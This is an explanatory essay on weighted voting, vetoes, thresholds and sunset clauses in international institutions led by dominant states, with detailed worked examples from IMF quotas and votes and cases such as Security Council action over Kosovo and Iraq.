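# Weighted voting, vetoes and sunset clauses in institutions led by dominant states

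## The choices a voting rule has to settle

Most international organisations take decisions by vote, so the states that found them have to agree on how many votes each member gets, how many votes carry a decision, who can block one, and how long any special right lasts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, lends to governments in financial crisis and has 191 members. The United States holds 16.49% of the votes, more than any other member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Major policy decisions need 85%, and the other 190 members together hold 83.51%, so the United States can block these decisions alone.

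### Terms

The *leader* is the state with the most power in or over an institution, usually its founder or largest contributor. At the IMF, it is the United States. A *rival* is a state that competes with the leader and could stay out of the institution, leave it or build an alternative. The Soviet Union, for example, stayed out of the satellite organisation Intelsat when Western states founded it in 1964. A state's *outside option* is what it can get by leaving the institution, joining another or acting alone. The United States had a good outside option in 1964 because it could have built a satellite system by itself.

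A member's *voting share* is the percentage of all votes that it holds. IMF documents call this "voting power", but scholars of voting use *voting power* to mean how often a member's vote can change the result. If three members hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and a decision needs more than half, any two members can pass it but none can alone. The member with 2% therefore has as much voting power, in the scholars' sense, as each of the others. *Basic votes* are distributed equally among members, whatever their size or contribution. At the IMF they make up 5.502% of all votes, under an amendment printed in the Irish Statute Book, or about 0.03% for each member.

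The *threshold* is the share of votes, or the number of members, needed to pass a decision, and a *supermajority* is any threshold above one half, such as two-thirds or 85%. Under a *double majority*, a decision must meet two thresholds. Amending the IMF's founding treaty requires approval from three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016). For a reform agreed in 2010, the three-fifths requirement meant 113 of the 189 members at the time. By April 2015 a majority of members had approved the reform package, but it still needed approval from the United States, the Congressional Research Service (2015) reported.

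A *blocking minority* is a group of members large enough to stop a decision. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, most proposals need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal on population takes at least four states, so the three largest cannot do it alone. This summary comes from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note compiled partly from conversations with language models. It is more useful for comparing many institutions than for checking the detailed rules of any one.

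A *legal veto* is a right the rules give a named state to block a decision alone. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) has one. A member has a *de facto veto* when its voting share is so large that the others can't reach the required supermajority without it. With a threshold of T per cent, that means any share above 100 − T. The United States has more than the 15% needed to block at a threshold of 85%, but it would not have a veto at 80%, where it would need more than 20%.

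The difference between a legal and a de facto veto matters most when power shifts. A legal veto lasts until the members amend the charter, however weak its holder becomes, while a de facto veto lapses once the holder's voting share falls below the blocking threshold. The holder may be able to prevent its share from falling that far. At the IMF, for example, changing the quotas that determine voting shares requires 85% of the total vote.

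The IMF's original treaty, the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (US Statutes at Large, 1945), also contained a rule in between. A majority of votes could change the official values of all members' currencies in the same proportion, but only if every member with 10% or more of the quotas approved. This gave a written veto to any member of that size, without naming countries. Any member could also exempt its own currency within 72 hours.

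A *sunset clause* ends a rule or privilege at a set date or event unless the members renew it. The EU's current voting rule, for example, came with a transition period that ran from 2014 to 2017. A *review clause* only commits members to reconsider a rule later, and the rule stays in force if they can't agree. The IMF's treaty, as published by Canada's Department of Justice, calls for a general review of quotas at least every five years and requires 85% of the votes for any change. A sunset clause therefore requires the state that holds a privilege to win a vote to keep it, rather than leaving its critics to win a vote to remove it, as a review clause does.

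### From unanimity to weighted votes

Early international bodies mostly avoided these questions by requiring all members to agree. Governments believed that a decision imposed on a state against its will violated its sovereignty. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) quotes Lord Robert Cecil, a British delegate at the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant, as saying that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous."

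The League, which began work in 1920 as the first general organisation for keeping the peace, largely followed Cecil. Article 5 of its founding treaty, reproduced with notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, required every member represented at a meeting to agree, both in the Council of leading states and in the Assembly of all members. The exceptions included procedure, which a majority could decide, and the admission of new members, which took two-thirds of the Assembly. *The Future of the Covenant*, a pamphlet of the time, answered critics who expected paralysis by noting that the parties' votes also did not count when the League reported on their dispute.

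That exception got a serious test in 1933, when the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan over its actions in Manchuria. Only Japan voted no, and its vote did not count. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League. Taking away a great power's ability to block had allowed the League to reach a decision, but it had also led that power to leave.

Other bodies had already moved further from unanimity. Technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries adopted majority voting, which governments could tolerate because the subjects were narrow and the delegates were often experts. Zamora traces weighted voting to a Rhine navigation commission, dated to 1804, which used it to choose a chief inspector. At the later International Institute of Agriculture, states chose their own level of contribution and received votes to match.

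At the IMF and the World Bank, which the Bretton Woods conference set up in 1944, members no longer chose their own voting weight. The Fund used a formula to estimate each state's economic strength and assigned quotas accordingly, and the Bank adopted the same weighting. A year later, the founders of the United Nations gave every state one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. They gave vetoes to only five states in the Security Council, which can pass resolutions that bind all members. Fewer states had a veto than under the League of Nations, where any state represented at a Council meeting could block a decision.

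Some institutions still decide by unanimity, including NATO, a military alliance, and the OECD, a policy forum of mostly rich countries. By Forethought's rough breakdown, 45% of 266 organisations founded since 1944 chose majority voting, 35% chose unanimity and 20% chose weighted votes.

### Ease of decision against the risk of being outvoted

One reason for this variety is a trade-off that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose K of a group's N members must agree before it acts. Each member faces two expected costs. C(K) is the harm from decisions that others make against its interests. It falls as K rises and reaches zero at K = N, because every member can then block any decision. D(K) is the cost of reaching agreement, and it rises with K. A rational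 member, choosing the rule before it knows what will come up for a vote, prefers the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K).

D rises especially fast near unanimity. A group that needs the consent of only some members can replace one that asks too much with another. Under unanimity it has no substitute, so each member can hold out for most of the gain.

Suppose fifteen states vote on a proposal, and each independently has an 80% chance of favouring it.

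| Votes needed | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that a state opposing it is outvoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| 12 of 15 | 65% | 45% |
| 15 of 15 | 3.5% | 0% |

Real states bargain, redraft and vote in groups, so the exact figures mean little. But the two columns fall together, and no threshold gives a high number in one and a low number in the other. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) judge all the major voting systems unsatisfactory and blame this design problem more than the great powers.

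The best K also depends on the subject of the decision. Buchanan and Tullock argued that where a decision could strip members of established rights, C stays high until the rule is close to unanimity, and a member may prefer no collective action to a weaker rule. International practice looks broadly similar. Forethought found the strictest rules on money, security and changes to the treaty itself.

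Buchanan and Tullock were writing about citizens, whom a government can compel, but an outvoted state can often ignore the result. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli (2006) modelled voting with no outside authority to enforce decisions and found that unanimity was the best rule over a wide range of conditions. An outvoted state can also leave, and treaties often provide for it. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common in those with weighted or majority voting than in those that require unanimity.

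The two curves also depend on members being interchangeable, so that any K of them can approve a decision. This is no longer true with weighted votes or vetoes. A leader with a veto has a C of zero at every threshold, while everyone else can still be outvoted and must also bear the cost of winning the leader's consent. No single threshold is then best for the whole group, and the members have to bargain over whose costs the rule will reduce.

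### The choices in order

A designer meets the questions roughly in this sequence, and each answer narrows the next.

1. Who must be brought in. Some states matter so much that the institution cannot do its job without them, and their outside options set the price of their membership. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, does not weight its votes. The United States wanted weighting and, in Forethought's account, refused to join without it.
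2. What votes rest on. The basis can be statehood, money paid in, economic size, population or use of a service (Intelsat at first counted telephone traffic). At ITER, the international fusion reactor project, votes follow contributions, which gives Europe 45.6% and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States 9.1% each. Sometimes governments simply haggle over the numbers, as EU members did in the Treaty of Nice.
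3. The threshold. It can vary by subject. The IMF needs half the votes to approve an individual loan programme, 70% to set the rates it charges and 85% to sell gold. Nobody can tell whom a threshold favours without knowing the voting shares.
4. Protection for small members. Basic votes and double majorities are the usual tools, and details matter. Most development banks of the 1970s gave each member a fixed number of basic votes, which count for less as the bank's capital grows. The Asian Development Bank, as Zamora points out, set basic votes at 20% of the total, so they keep pace.
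5. Named vetoes. The founders decide whether any state gets a legal veto, and over which subjects. A leader whose voting share already gives it a de facto veto has less reason to ask for one.
6. Time limits. A privilege can have an end date, a review or neither. Intelsat's first voting terms were explicitly interim and lasted from 1964 to 1973. The agreements that replaced them capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellites.
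7. Amendment. This comes last but governs the rest, because a state that can block amendments can preserve every earlier choice that suits it. The IMF's 1944 treaty went further and barred any change to a member's quota without that member's consent.

The same device can restrain a leader or protect it. If a decision needs T percent of the votes, a leader with *s* percent can pass it alone if *s* is at least T, and block it alone if *s* is more than 100 − T. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder for the leader to dictate and easier for it to obstruct, and which effect matters depends on the leader's share. With 16.49% of the votes, the United States could never pass a decision alone at the IMF, so the 85% threshold only adds to what it can block.

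Under Intelsat's interim terms, the United States' share of the vote could not fall below 50.5%, so a simple majority would have let it run the organisation alone. For fourteen key decisions, the members instead required the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% whenever they could not all agree. The United States kept its veto but needed some European support to pass these decisions. It secured an exception for decisions on the budget, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites. After 60 days, the extra requirement for these dropped to 8.5%, which it could meet without any European votes.

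## Why leaders accept binding votes and weaker states accept unequal ones

Nobody can force a state to join an international institution, so a designer must first find terms that every necessary member prefers to its outside option. Suppose a leader and two followers, A and B, can together produce benefits worth 100 a year, and assume for now that each member's share of the benefits matches its voting share. The leader could get 40 a year alone, and each follower 15. The leader will therefore refuse any voting share below 40%. Each follower needs at least 15%, so the leader can have at most 70%.

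| What changes | Leader's outside option | A's | B's | Voting share the leader can hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 40 | 15 | 15 | 40–70% |
| The leader can do more alone | 55 | 15 | 15 | 55–70% |
| A can join another institution | 40 | 30 | 15 | 40–55% |
| The leader and A both improve | 55 | 30 | 15 | 55% only |
| The others can go ahead without B | 40 | 15 | 5 | 40–80% |

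When the leader and A both improve their outside options, only one division is still acceptable to all three (55%, 30% and 15%), and any further improvement makes agreement impossible. Governments also don't know each other's outside options exactly, and each has a reason to overstate its own, so they can fail to reach a deal that would have suited them all.

Benefits do not necessarily match voting shares. A leader with 55% of the votes could take everything under a simple majority. With a threshold of 70%, it would also need the vote of A or B, but because it needs only one of them, it could play them off against each other. *Voting and vetoing* (Winter 1996) showed that in a pure bargaining model, committee members without a veto end up with nothing. Followers who foresee this will want protection that does not depend on winning votes, such as treaty limits on what the members may decide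 or an easy way to leave.

### What each side gets from signing

In *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars, G. John Ikenberry describes the choice facing a state that has just won a war and will have less power later. It can take as much as possible at once, or it can give up some immediate gains for rules that other states will still accept when it is weaker. Weaker states fear both that the leader will dominate them and that it will abandon them. Binding rules ease both fears, and the leader gets an order that it does not have to maintain by coercion.

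Suppose the leader now takes 70 a year but spends 10 of it on overcoming resistance. A generation later, each follower's outside option has risen to 30, so the leader can get only 40. Over one year from each period, the leader gets 60 + 40 = 100 and the followers get 30 + 60 = 90. A charter that fixed the leader's share at 54% throughout would give the leader 108 and the followers 92. Both would gain because the leader would no longer spend 10 on overcoming resistance.

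In the second period, however, each follower would receive 23 inside the institution and could get 30 outside, so it would leave unless leaving also caused it losses of more than 7. Ikenberry argued that institutions become harder to leave because governments and firms adapt to them. Without such losses, the leader's early restraint would bring it no lasting benefit.

China is a partial test. Its share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), while its voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank lagged far behind. China stayed in both but also founded its own bank. Scholars disagree about whether the order built after 1945 will survive. A Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that any new or restored order will depend on middle powers, regional bodies and non-state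 groups.

Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* that a weaker state may join an institution because the leader and its partners can go ahead without it, which he called "go-it-alone power". He was responding to the usual view that a state would not join voluntarily unless it expected to gain. Once the others cooperate, the old status quo is gone, and the state left outside has to choose between joining and something worse. In the last row of the table, B used to get 15 but would now get 5 by staying out. It will sign for 10, although it would have preferred that the institution had never existed. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, argued that some states join while fully expecting to be worse off than they were before cooperation began.

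One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada and the United States signed a bilateral trade agreement in 1988, which left Mexico's exporters at a disadvantage to Canada's in the US market. Another case is European monetary integration, where the founders left the terms loose by, for example, letting governments adjust their exchange rates periodically under the European Monetary System. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, suggested that founders do this to give the losers some chance of softening the terms later, which makes them less likely to attack the whole arrangement. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join, but disagreed with his explanation of why states had largely stopped forming coalitions against the strongest power.

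Neither Ikenberry nor Gruber explains why some institutions use vetoes and others use majority voting. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, collected case studies that tested conjectures about such choices. They expected each member to have less control as membership grows, which limits hold-outs, and unequal contributions to produce unequal control. They also expected more blocking rights when future conditions are uncertain, because governments want insurance against decisions they can't foresee. A large institution facing an uncertain future therefore has reasons both to limit vetoes and to keep them.

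They described the findings on control as mostly positive but sparse. Their best example of unequal contributions is the European Payments Union, through which European governments settled trade debts after the Second World War. The United States supplied the hard currency and wanted the Union to influence European economic policies, so it secured majority voting on the managing board. The Europeans limited the board's authority, and each government could veto the board's decisions in a parent organisation. Civil aviation contradicted the conjecture that each state has less control when more states take part. Many states participated, but they still required unanimity on fares for major routes because they saw air transport as a matter of sovereignty and security.

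### Informal influence at the IMF

A leader may also accept a modest voting share because it has other means of control. Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* that international organisations follow formal rules in ordinary times and informal ones when the leader's urgent interests are at stake. A state with good alternatives to an organisation can't credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly. The other members therefore let the leader take temporary control in such cases, provided it doesn't do so too often. In return, the leader remains a member and leaves routine business to the organisation. If it takes control too often, the others stop regarding the organisation as legitimate, and the leader's influence there loses value.

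This helps to explain how a state with about 17% of the votes could direct some IMF decisions. The managing director presents each loan programme to the Executive Board, which votes on it but can't amend it, because staff have already negotiated it with the borrower. The Board almost always approves unanimously. Most directors don't join the negotiations or see the confidential instructions for them. The US director, however, routinely interviewed the heads of staff missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in negotiations over Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. Confidentiality and unanimity help the one member with enough officials and contacts to influence a proposal before the vote, even though they appear to protect the staff's independence.

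Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, tested the argument on the Fund's records for 96 countries that had programmes between 1992 and 2002. The records divide loan conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on public borrowing or bank reform. Stone measured how widely the Fund intervened in a country's policies by counting the categories that applied at each review, and found an average of about six.

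Stone first estimated which countries obtained programmes. A country without one might never have applied, or the Fund might have turned it down, so Stone modelled the government's decision to apply separately from the Fund's decision to approve. Stone assumed that some factors, such as a recent election, affected only the government's decision, and that others, such as US aid, affected only the Fund's. Recipients of US aid were 39% more likely to win approval, while aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect.

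The second step was to analyze the scope of the conditions. Among financially vulnerable countries with capable administrations, an increase of one standard deviation in US aid was associated with a one-third reduction in scope. This benefit disappeared for countries less vulnerable than the average borrower. For the least vulnerable countries with weak administrations, more aid was associated with about 20% more conditions, though few countries fell into that group. Vulnerability made no difference for countries without US aid. A borrower's own IMF quota, which largely determines its votes, also made no difference.

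US dominance alone does not easily explain that pattern, because it should help allies in good times as well as bad. The pattern does fit Stone's account, in which governments save their influence with Washington for emergencies. The evidence has limits. The United States does not give aid at random, and the 39% estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The count of categories does not measure how harsh each condition is, and the data omit steps that countries had to take before approval. Stone expected the United States to intervene only to soften terms, but in Indonesia it reportedly pressed for intrusive financial reforms over the objections of other Board members.

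The leader may not even have to intervene. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found that the World Bank gave softer conditions to countries aligned with the United States, but found no sign that borrowers had traded favours with Washington to get them. They suggest that the Bank's staff anticipate what the United States wants, which a rule against lobbying would not prevent.

### Acting without the Security Council

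A leading state that cannot win a Security Council vote can often use force without one. Erik Voeten modelled this in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) to explain why the Council approved so much more after the Cold War, although its permanent members still disagreed and still had vetoes. He argued that the United States could now act more easily without the Council, so a state that preferred no action might vote for a limited operation if the United States would otherwise intervene on its own terms.

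In a simplified example, the possible decisions lie on a scale from 0, no action, to 10, the full campaign the leader wants. Each state loses one point for every step between the outcome and its own ideal, and the leader loses another 3 points if it acts without authorisation. The leader therefore accepts any resolution at 7 or above. An opponent whose ideal is 0 would normally veto everything. But if it expects the leader to carry out the full campaign anyway, a veto would leave it with a loss of 10, so it is no worse off with any resolution from 7 to 10. The veto still exists in law but no longer protects the status quo. If the leader lost more than 10 points by acting alone, it would not do so, and the opponent would go back to blocking.

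Kosovo fits this only in part, because the leader's outside option changed what Russia would accept only after the leader had used it. NATO threatened force against Yugoslavia, and Russia made clear that it would veto any resolution authorising it. NATO began bombing in March 1999 without a resolution. Two days later Russia proposed one demanding that the bombing stop, and lost by 12 votes to 3. In June the Security Council approved a UN administration and an international security force for Kosovo by 14 votes to none, with Russia in favour and China abstaining.

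Iraq followed a similar course. In November 2002, with the United States openly preparing for war, all fifteen Council members voted to send weapons inspectors back and to warn Iraq of "serious consequences". Voeten's model predicts this sort of compromise. In March 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain gave up on a further resolution, which France had said it would oppose, and the invasion began within days. In May the Council recognised the United States and the United Kingdom as occupying powers, with no votes against.

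The opponents may have refused because they doubted that the leader would go to war without their approval, at least over Kosovo, though they could hardly have doubted it over Iraq by March 2003. A better explanation is that, even if they expected a war anyway, voting for it would have hurt them with voters at home or gone against their stated principles. In the example, if an opponent loses more than 3 points by endorsing the campaign, no resolution is acceptable to both it and the leader. The leader may also care too little about approval to offer much for it. Without these additions, the simple model wrongly predicts agreement over both Kosovo and Iraq.

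Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* gives a different reason for seeking a vote. The Council's members have varied interests, so foreign governments and publics can take their approval as a sign that a powerful state's aims are limited. On this view, the leader wants support from states that may not sit on the Council, as well as the opponents' concessions. The 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, fits this account well. Other governments paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion it cost the United States. They made no comparable contribution to the Iraq War in 2003.

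Syria in 2013 fits Voeten's model more clearly. *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013), a post on the political science site Good Authority, applied the model when an American threat of air strikes led to an agreement with Russia on removing Syria's chemical weapons. Russia had vetoed several earlier resolutions on Syria, but the Council backed this plan unanimously later that month. Congress might well have refused to support the strikes, so even an uncertain threat seems to have been enough to get Russia's agreement.

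### Ways around the formal vote

Control can leave the formal vote by several routes, and most of them leave some evidence.

A leader's influence is hardest to detect when decisions are made by consensus. When a chair announces agreement without counting votes, members that would have lost have little reason to object, and nobody can later tell who gave way. A record of unanimous decisions is therefore weak evidence that members agreed. Exceptions to normal policy that mostly benefit the leader's allies are better evidence of its influence, as are proposals that change after private talks with the leader but never in the meeting. Requiring consensus also lets one state stop routine business. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body that the body had too few members to hear cases.

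The choice of an institution's head works in a similar way. By custom an American leads the World Bank and a European leads the IMF. In 2000 the United States rejected Germany's first candidate for the IMF, Caio Koch-Weser, without using a formal veto, and Germany put forward Horst Köhler instead. Staffing can reinforce the effect. According to Clark and Dolan, about a quarter of the World Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015 were US citizens, and the next largest nationality made up about 6%. Observers can look for posts that always go to the same country and candidates who withdraw before any vote.

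A state can change a voting rule directly by withholding money. In 1985 the US Congress decided to cut the American contribution to the UN budget from 25% to 20% unless members received votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly kept one vote per state, but in 1986 it agreed that the committee reviewing the budget should decide by consensus. This gave the United States, the largest contributor, a way to block spending plans without a larger share of the votes.

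A dominant state can also stop paying after it loses a vote. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. American laws from the 1990s barred funding for any UN agency that did so, and the United States stopped paying its 22% of the budget. It lost its vote in UNESCO in 2013 and left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

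Non-payment and exit increased sharply in 2025 and 2026. The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, and in early 2026 UN officials put its arrears to that budget at about $2.2 billion, more than 95% of what all members owed. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state whose arrears reach two years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly but not in the Security Council, so the penalty does not affect the veto. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026, with roughly $260 million in dues unpaid. In the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN's climate convention.

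A designer can make some of these routes less attractive by requiring advance payments and long notice periods and by publishing a record of votes. None of these measures can hold a state that is willing to accept the consequences, and rules that penalize leaving too heavily may deter a leader from joining at all.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations fit when the leader gets much of what it wants, which is most of the time. Their predictions differ when the leader is about to lose on something important. If Ikenberry is right, a far-sighted leader should sometimes accept the defeat to keep the others' consent. Stone would expect the leader to get an informal exception, and Voeten would expect a compromise under threat. Gruber would expect the weaker states to give way wherever the leader could do well without them.

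Kosovo, Iraq and UNESCO count against a strong version of Ikenberry's argument, since the United States did not accept the result in any of these cases. The IMF evidence favours Stone, because the United States could shape loans to its allies without leaving the Fund or winning an open vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has lowered its voting share at the international financial institutions over time to make room for new members. A leader that relied only on its formal share would have been less willing to do so, though the United States kept enough votes at the IMF for its de facto veto.

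The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 also appear to fit Stone's argument, though subject matter may explain them better than voting rules. The United States stayed in the IMF and the World Bank, where it has the most votes and strong informal influence. It left the World Health Organization and chose to leave UNESCO, where it had one vote like every other member, but the administration also objected to what these bodies did. The decision to leave the climate convention is hard for any theory based on votes to explain, because its members decide by consensus and the United States could already block decisions there.

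The United States also left the World Health Organization while nearly all the other members stayed, the reverse of the danger Ikenberry had in mind, that followers would leave as the leader weakened. In May 2025, with the American departure already under way, the remaining members adopted an agreement on future pandemics and raised their own dues. So membership can be sticky for weaker states but not for the leader.

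Deciding between Ikenberry's and Gruber's accounts is harder, because a state can value an institution today and still wish that nobody had created it. When Trump threatened to end the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2017, Mexico fought to keep it. Both accounts predict this, Gruber's because Mexican industry had by then spent two decades adapting to the American market. Mexico's preferences before the agreement are better evidence. President Carlos Salinas at first opposed a free trade agreement with the United States and looked to Europe for investment, then changed course in 1990, when the agreement between Canada and the United States was already in force. The timing favours Gruber's account, although Europe's preoccupation with its eastern countries after the fall of communism also pushed Mexico towards the United States.

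## Basing votes on economic weight: the IMF

The United States has kept its veto at the IMF even though its voting share has fallen. The quotas that governments negotiated at Bretton Woods in 1944 would have given it about 28% of the votes, and it now has 16.49%. China has 6.08%, slightly less than Japan, although China's economy is several times larger. Both results follow from how the Fund turns economic size into votes and from who must approve changes to a member's share.

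### From a quota to a voting share

A quota is the sum a member commits to the Fund. It is measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's own unit of account, each worth about $1.34 in 2026. The quota sets how much the member must pay in, guides how much it can borrow, and determines its share of any new SDRs the Fund creates for governments to hold as reserves. Each member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus a number of basic votes that is the same for all members.

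Ethiopia's quota is SDR 300.7 million (Yaregal 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). Its voting share can be calculated from this quota in five steps.

1. Dividing SDR 300.7 million by 100,000 gives Ethiopia 3,007 quota votes.
2. All members' quotas add up to about SDR 476.4 billion, or 4,764,000 quota votes.
3. Basic votes must make up 5.502% of all votes, so quota votes are the other 94.498%. The total is therefore 4,764,000 ÷ 0.94498, or about 5,041,400 votes.
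4. That leaves about 277,400 basic votes, or 1,452 for each of the 191 members.
5. Ethiopia has 3,007 + 1,452 = 4,459 votes, which is 0.088% of the total.

Basic votes raise Ethiopia's voting share by two-fifths from the 0.063% it would have with quota votes alone. They lower the United States' share from 17.42% to 16.49%.

*A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report on quota reform (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), traces the decline of the IMF's basic votes. They made up 11.3% of all votes at the founding and rose to about 16% in the late 1950s, after new members had joined without a general increase in quotas. Each member had a fixed number of basic votes, so their share shrank to about 2% as quotas grew. A reform agreed in 2008 stopped the decline by tripling the number of basic votes and setting them at a fixed percentage of the total.

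Restoring basic votes to their original 11.3% of the total would raise Ethiopia's share to about 0.115% and reduce the United States' to 15.5%, still enough for a veto. The United States would lose its veto only if basic votes rose above about 14%. The reform would help most small members, but it would also reduce China's share to 5.7%, worsening the largest mismatch between votes and economic weight.

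### What 50%, 70% and 85% allow

| Threshold | Examples | Can the United States block alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50% of votes cast | Loans to individual countries and most daily business | No |
| 70% of all votes | Interest rates on the Fund's loans; suspending a member's voting rights | No, it needs allies with another 13.5% |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas; creating SDRs; selling gold; expelling a member; amending the treaty (with three-fifths of members) | Yes |

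The 70% and 85% thresholds are percentages of all votes, including those not cast. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and the United States can block an 85% decision without attending. As its share fell towards 20% in the 1970s, members preserved its veto by raising the threshold for the most important decisions from 80% to 85%.

Rich countries hold about 59% of the votes, enough to approve a loan but not to meet a 70% threshold. Developing countries can't do either without them. On the Executive Board, which approves loans, most member countries don't vote separately. Ethiopia shares a director with 16 other African countries, and this director casts all 17 countries' votes, 1.40% of the total, as a block.

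European members can also block an 85% decision if they act together. The United Kingdom and the twenty countries that used the euro in 2025 have about 25.6% of the votes, and Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy alone have about 16.4%. The ten countries that belonged to BRICS in 2025, a group of emerging economies including China, India, Brazil and Russia, have nearly 17%, which is also enough to block such a decision. This veto does not help them much, because they want to change the shares and a veto can only keep them as they are.

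### The quota formula

The Fund has a formula for estimating what each member's quota ought to be. Members agreed the current version in 2008:

**Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95**

Each variable is the member's percentage of the total for all members.

| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 50% | Average output over three years, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity |
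| Openness | 30% | Payments to and receipts from other countries, such as trade and investment income, averaged over five years |
| Variability | 15% | How far current receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend over thirteen years |
| Reserves | 5% | Average official reserves, such as foreign currency and gold, over twelve months |

Purchasing power parity adjusts for the same goods and services costing less in some countries than in others. In the overall formula, GDP at market rates has a weight of 30%, the same as openness, and GDP at purchasing power parity has a weight of 20%.

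Suppose a country has 10% of world GDP at market rates and 15% at purchasing power parity. Its blended GDP share is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12%. If its shares of openness, variability and reserves are 8%, 6% and 10%, its weighted total is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 9.8%.

The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, then narrows the gaps between members. If one country's weighted total is 400 times another's, compression reduces that ratio to about 296. The Fund finally rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

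### Why the formula does not set quotas

The formula gives the United States a calculated quota share of about 14.8%, but its actual share is 17.4%. The formula guides negotiations, and the members decide how to use it. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote the first version in 1943, later recalled that Harry Dexter White had specified the results in advance. The United States was to have the largest quota, Britain with its colonies about half as much, and the Soviet Union and China the third and fourth largest. Mikesell then looked for variables and weights that would produce this ranking.

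A change to quotas needs 85% of the votes and the consent of each member affected. Shares therefore normally change only when members agree to increase total quotas and give some countries larger percentage increases than others. They can distribute an increase in proportion to existing quotas, which leaves shares unchanged, by the formula, or by special arrangement for particular countries. On average, members have distributed about 70% of past increases in proportion to existing quotas.

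Colodenco and colleagues used the Fund's 2024 data set, which runs to 2022, to calculate what would happen if members ignored these obstacles and made every quota match the formula.

| Group | Present quota share | Share under the formula | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 17.43% | 14.78% | −2.65 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.48% | 22.07% | −4.40 |
| Japan | 6.47% | 4.34% | −2.13 |
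| China | 6.40% | 14.61% | +8.21 |
| Other emerging and developing Asia | 6.58% | 9.05% | +2.47 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.92% | 6.46% | −1.46 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.53% | 2.72% | −0.80 |

Once basic votes are added, the United States' voting share would fall from 16.49% to 13.99%, and China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. The United States would lose its veto, and China's share would be too small for one. The euro area and the United Kingdom would together still hold more than 21%, enough to keep their joint veto.

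Under strict use of the present formula, emerging and developing countries other than China would together lose a quarter of a percentage point of quota share. The share of the poorest quarter of members would fall from 3.44% to 2.85%. Counting only changes of more than a hundredth of a percentage point, 70 countries would lose quota share and 56 would gain. Colodenco and colleagues, who want developing countries to have more say, therefore reject strict use of the formula. They also point out that the pandemic distorted the GDP figures for 2020 and 2021, and hit emerging economies harder on average.

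In practice, realignment would be much slower. The next table shows what would happen if members raised quotas by 50% several times and distributed each increase entirely by the formula, assuming calculated shares stayed at the levels in the simulation.

| | US voting share | China's voting share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 16.49% | 6.08% |
| After one increase | 15.67% | 8.66% |
| After two | 15.11% | 10.39% |
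| After three | 14.74% | 11.54% |

The United States would keep its veto through two such increases, so members could have raised China's share by about two and a half points in 2023 without ending the veto. When they agreed that year to increase quotas by half, they left all shares unchanged.

### From the 2010 reform to the 16th review

The 14th general review in 2010 produced the last realignment. Members agreed to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies. China's voting share was due to rise from about 3.8% to 6.1%, with the increase coming mainly from European countries' shares. The United States would lose only about 0.2 percentage points.

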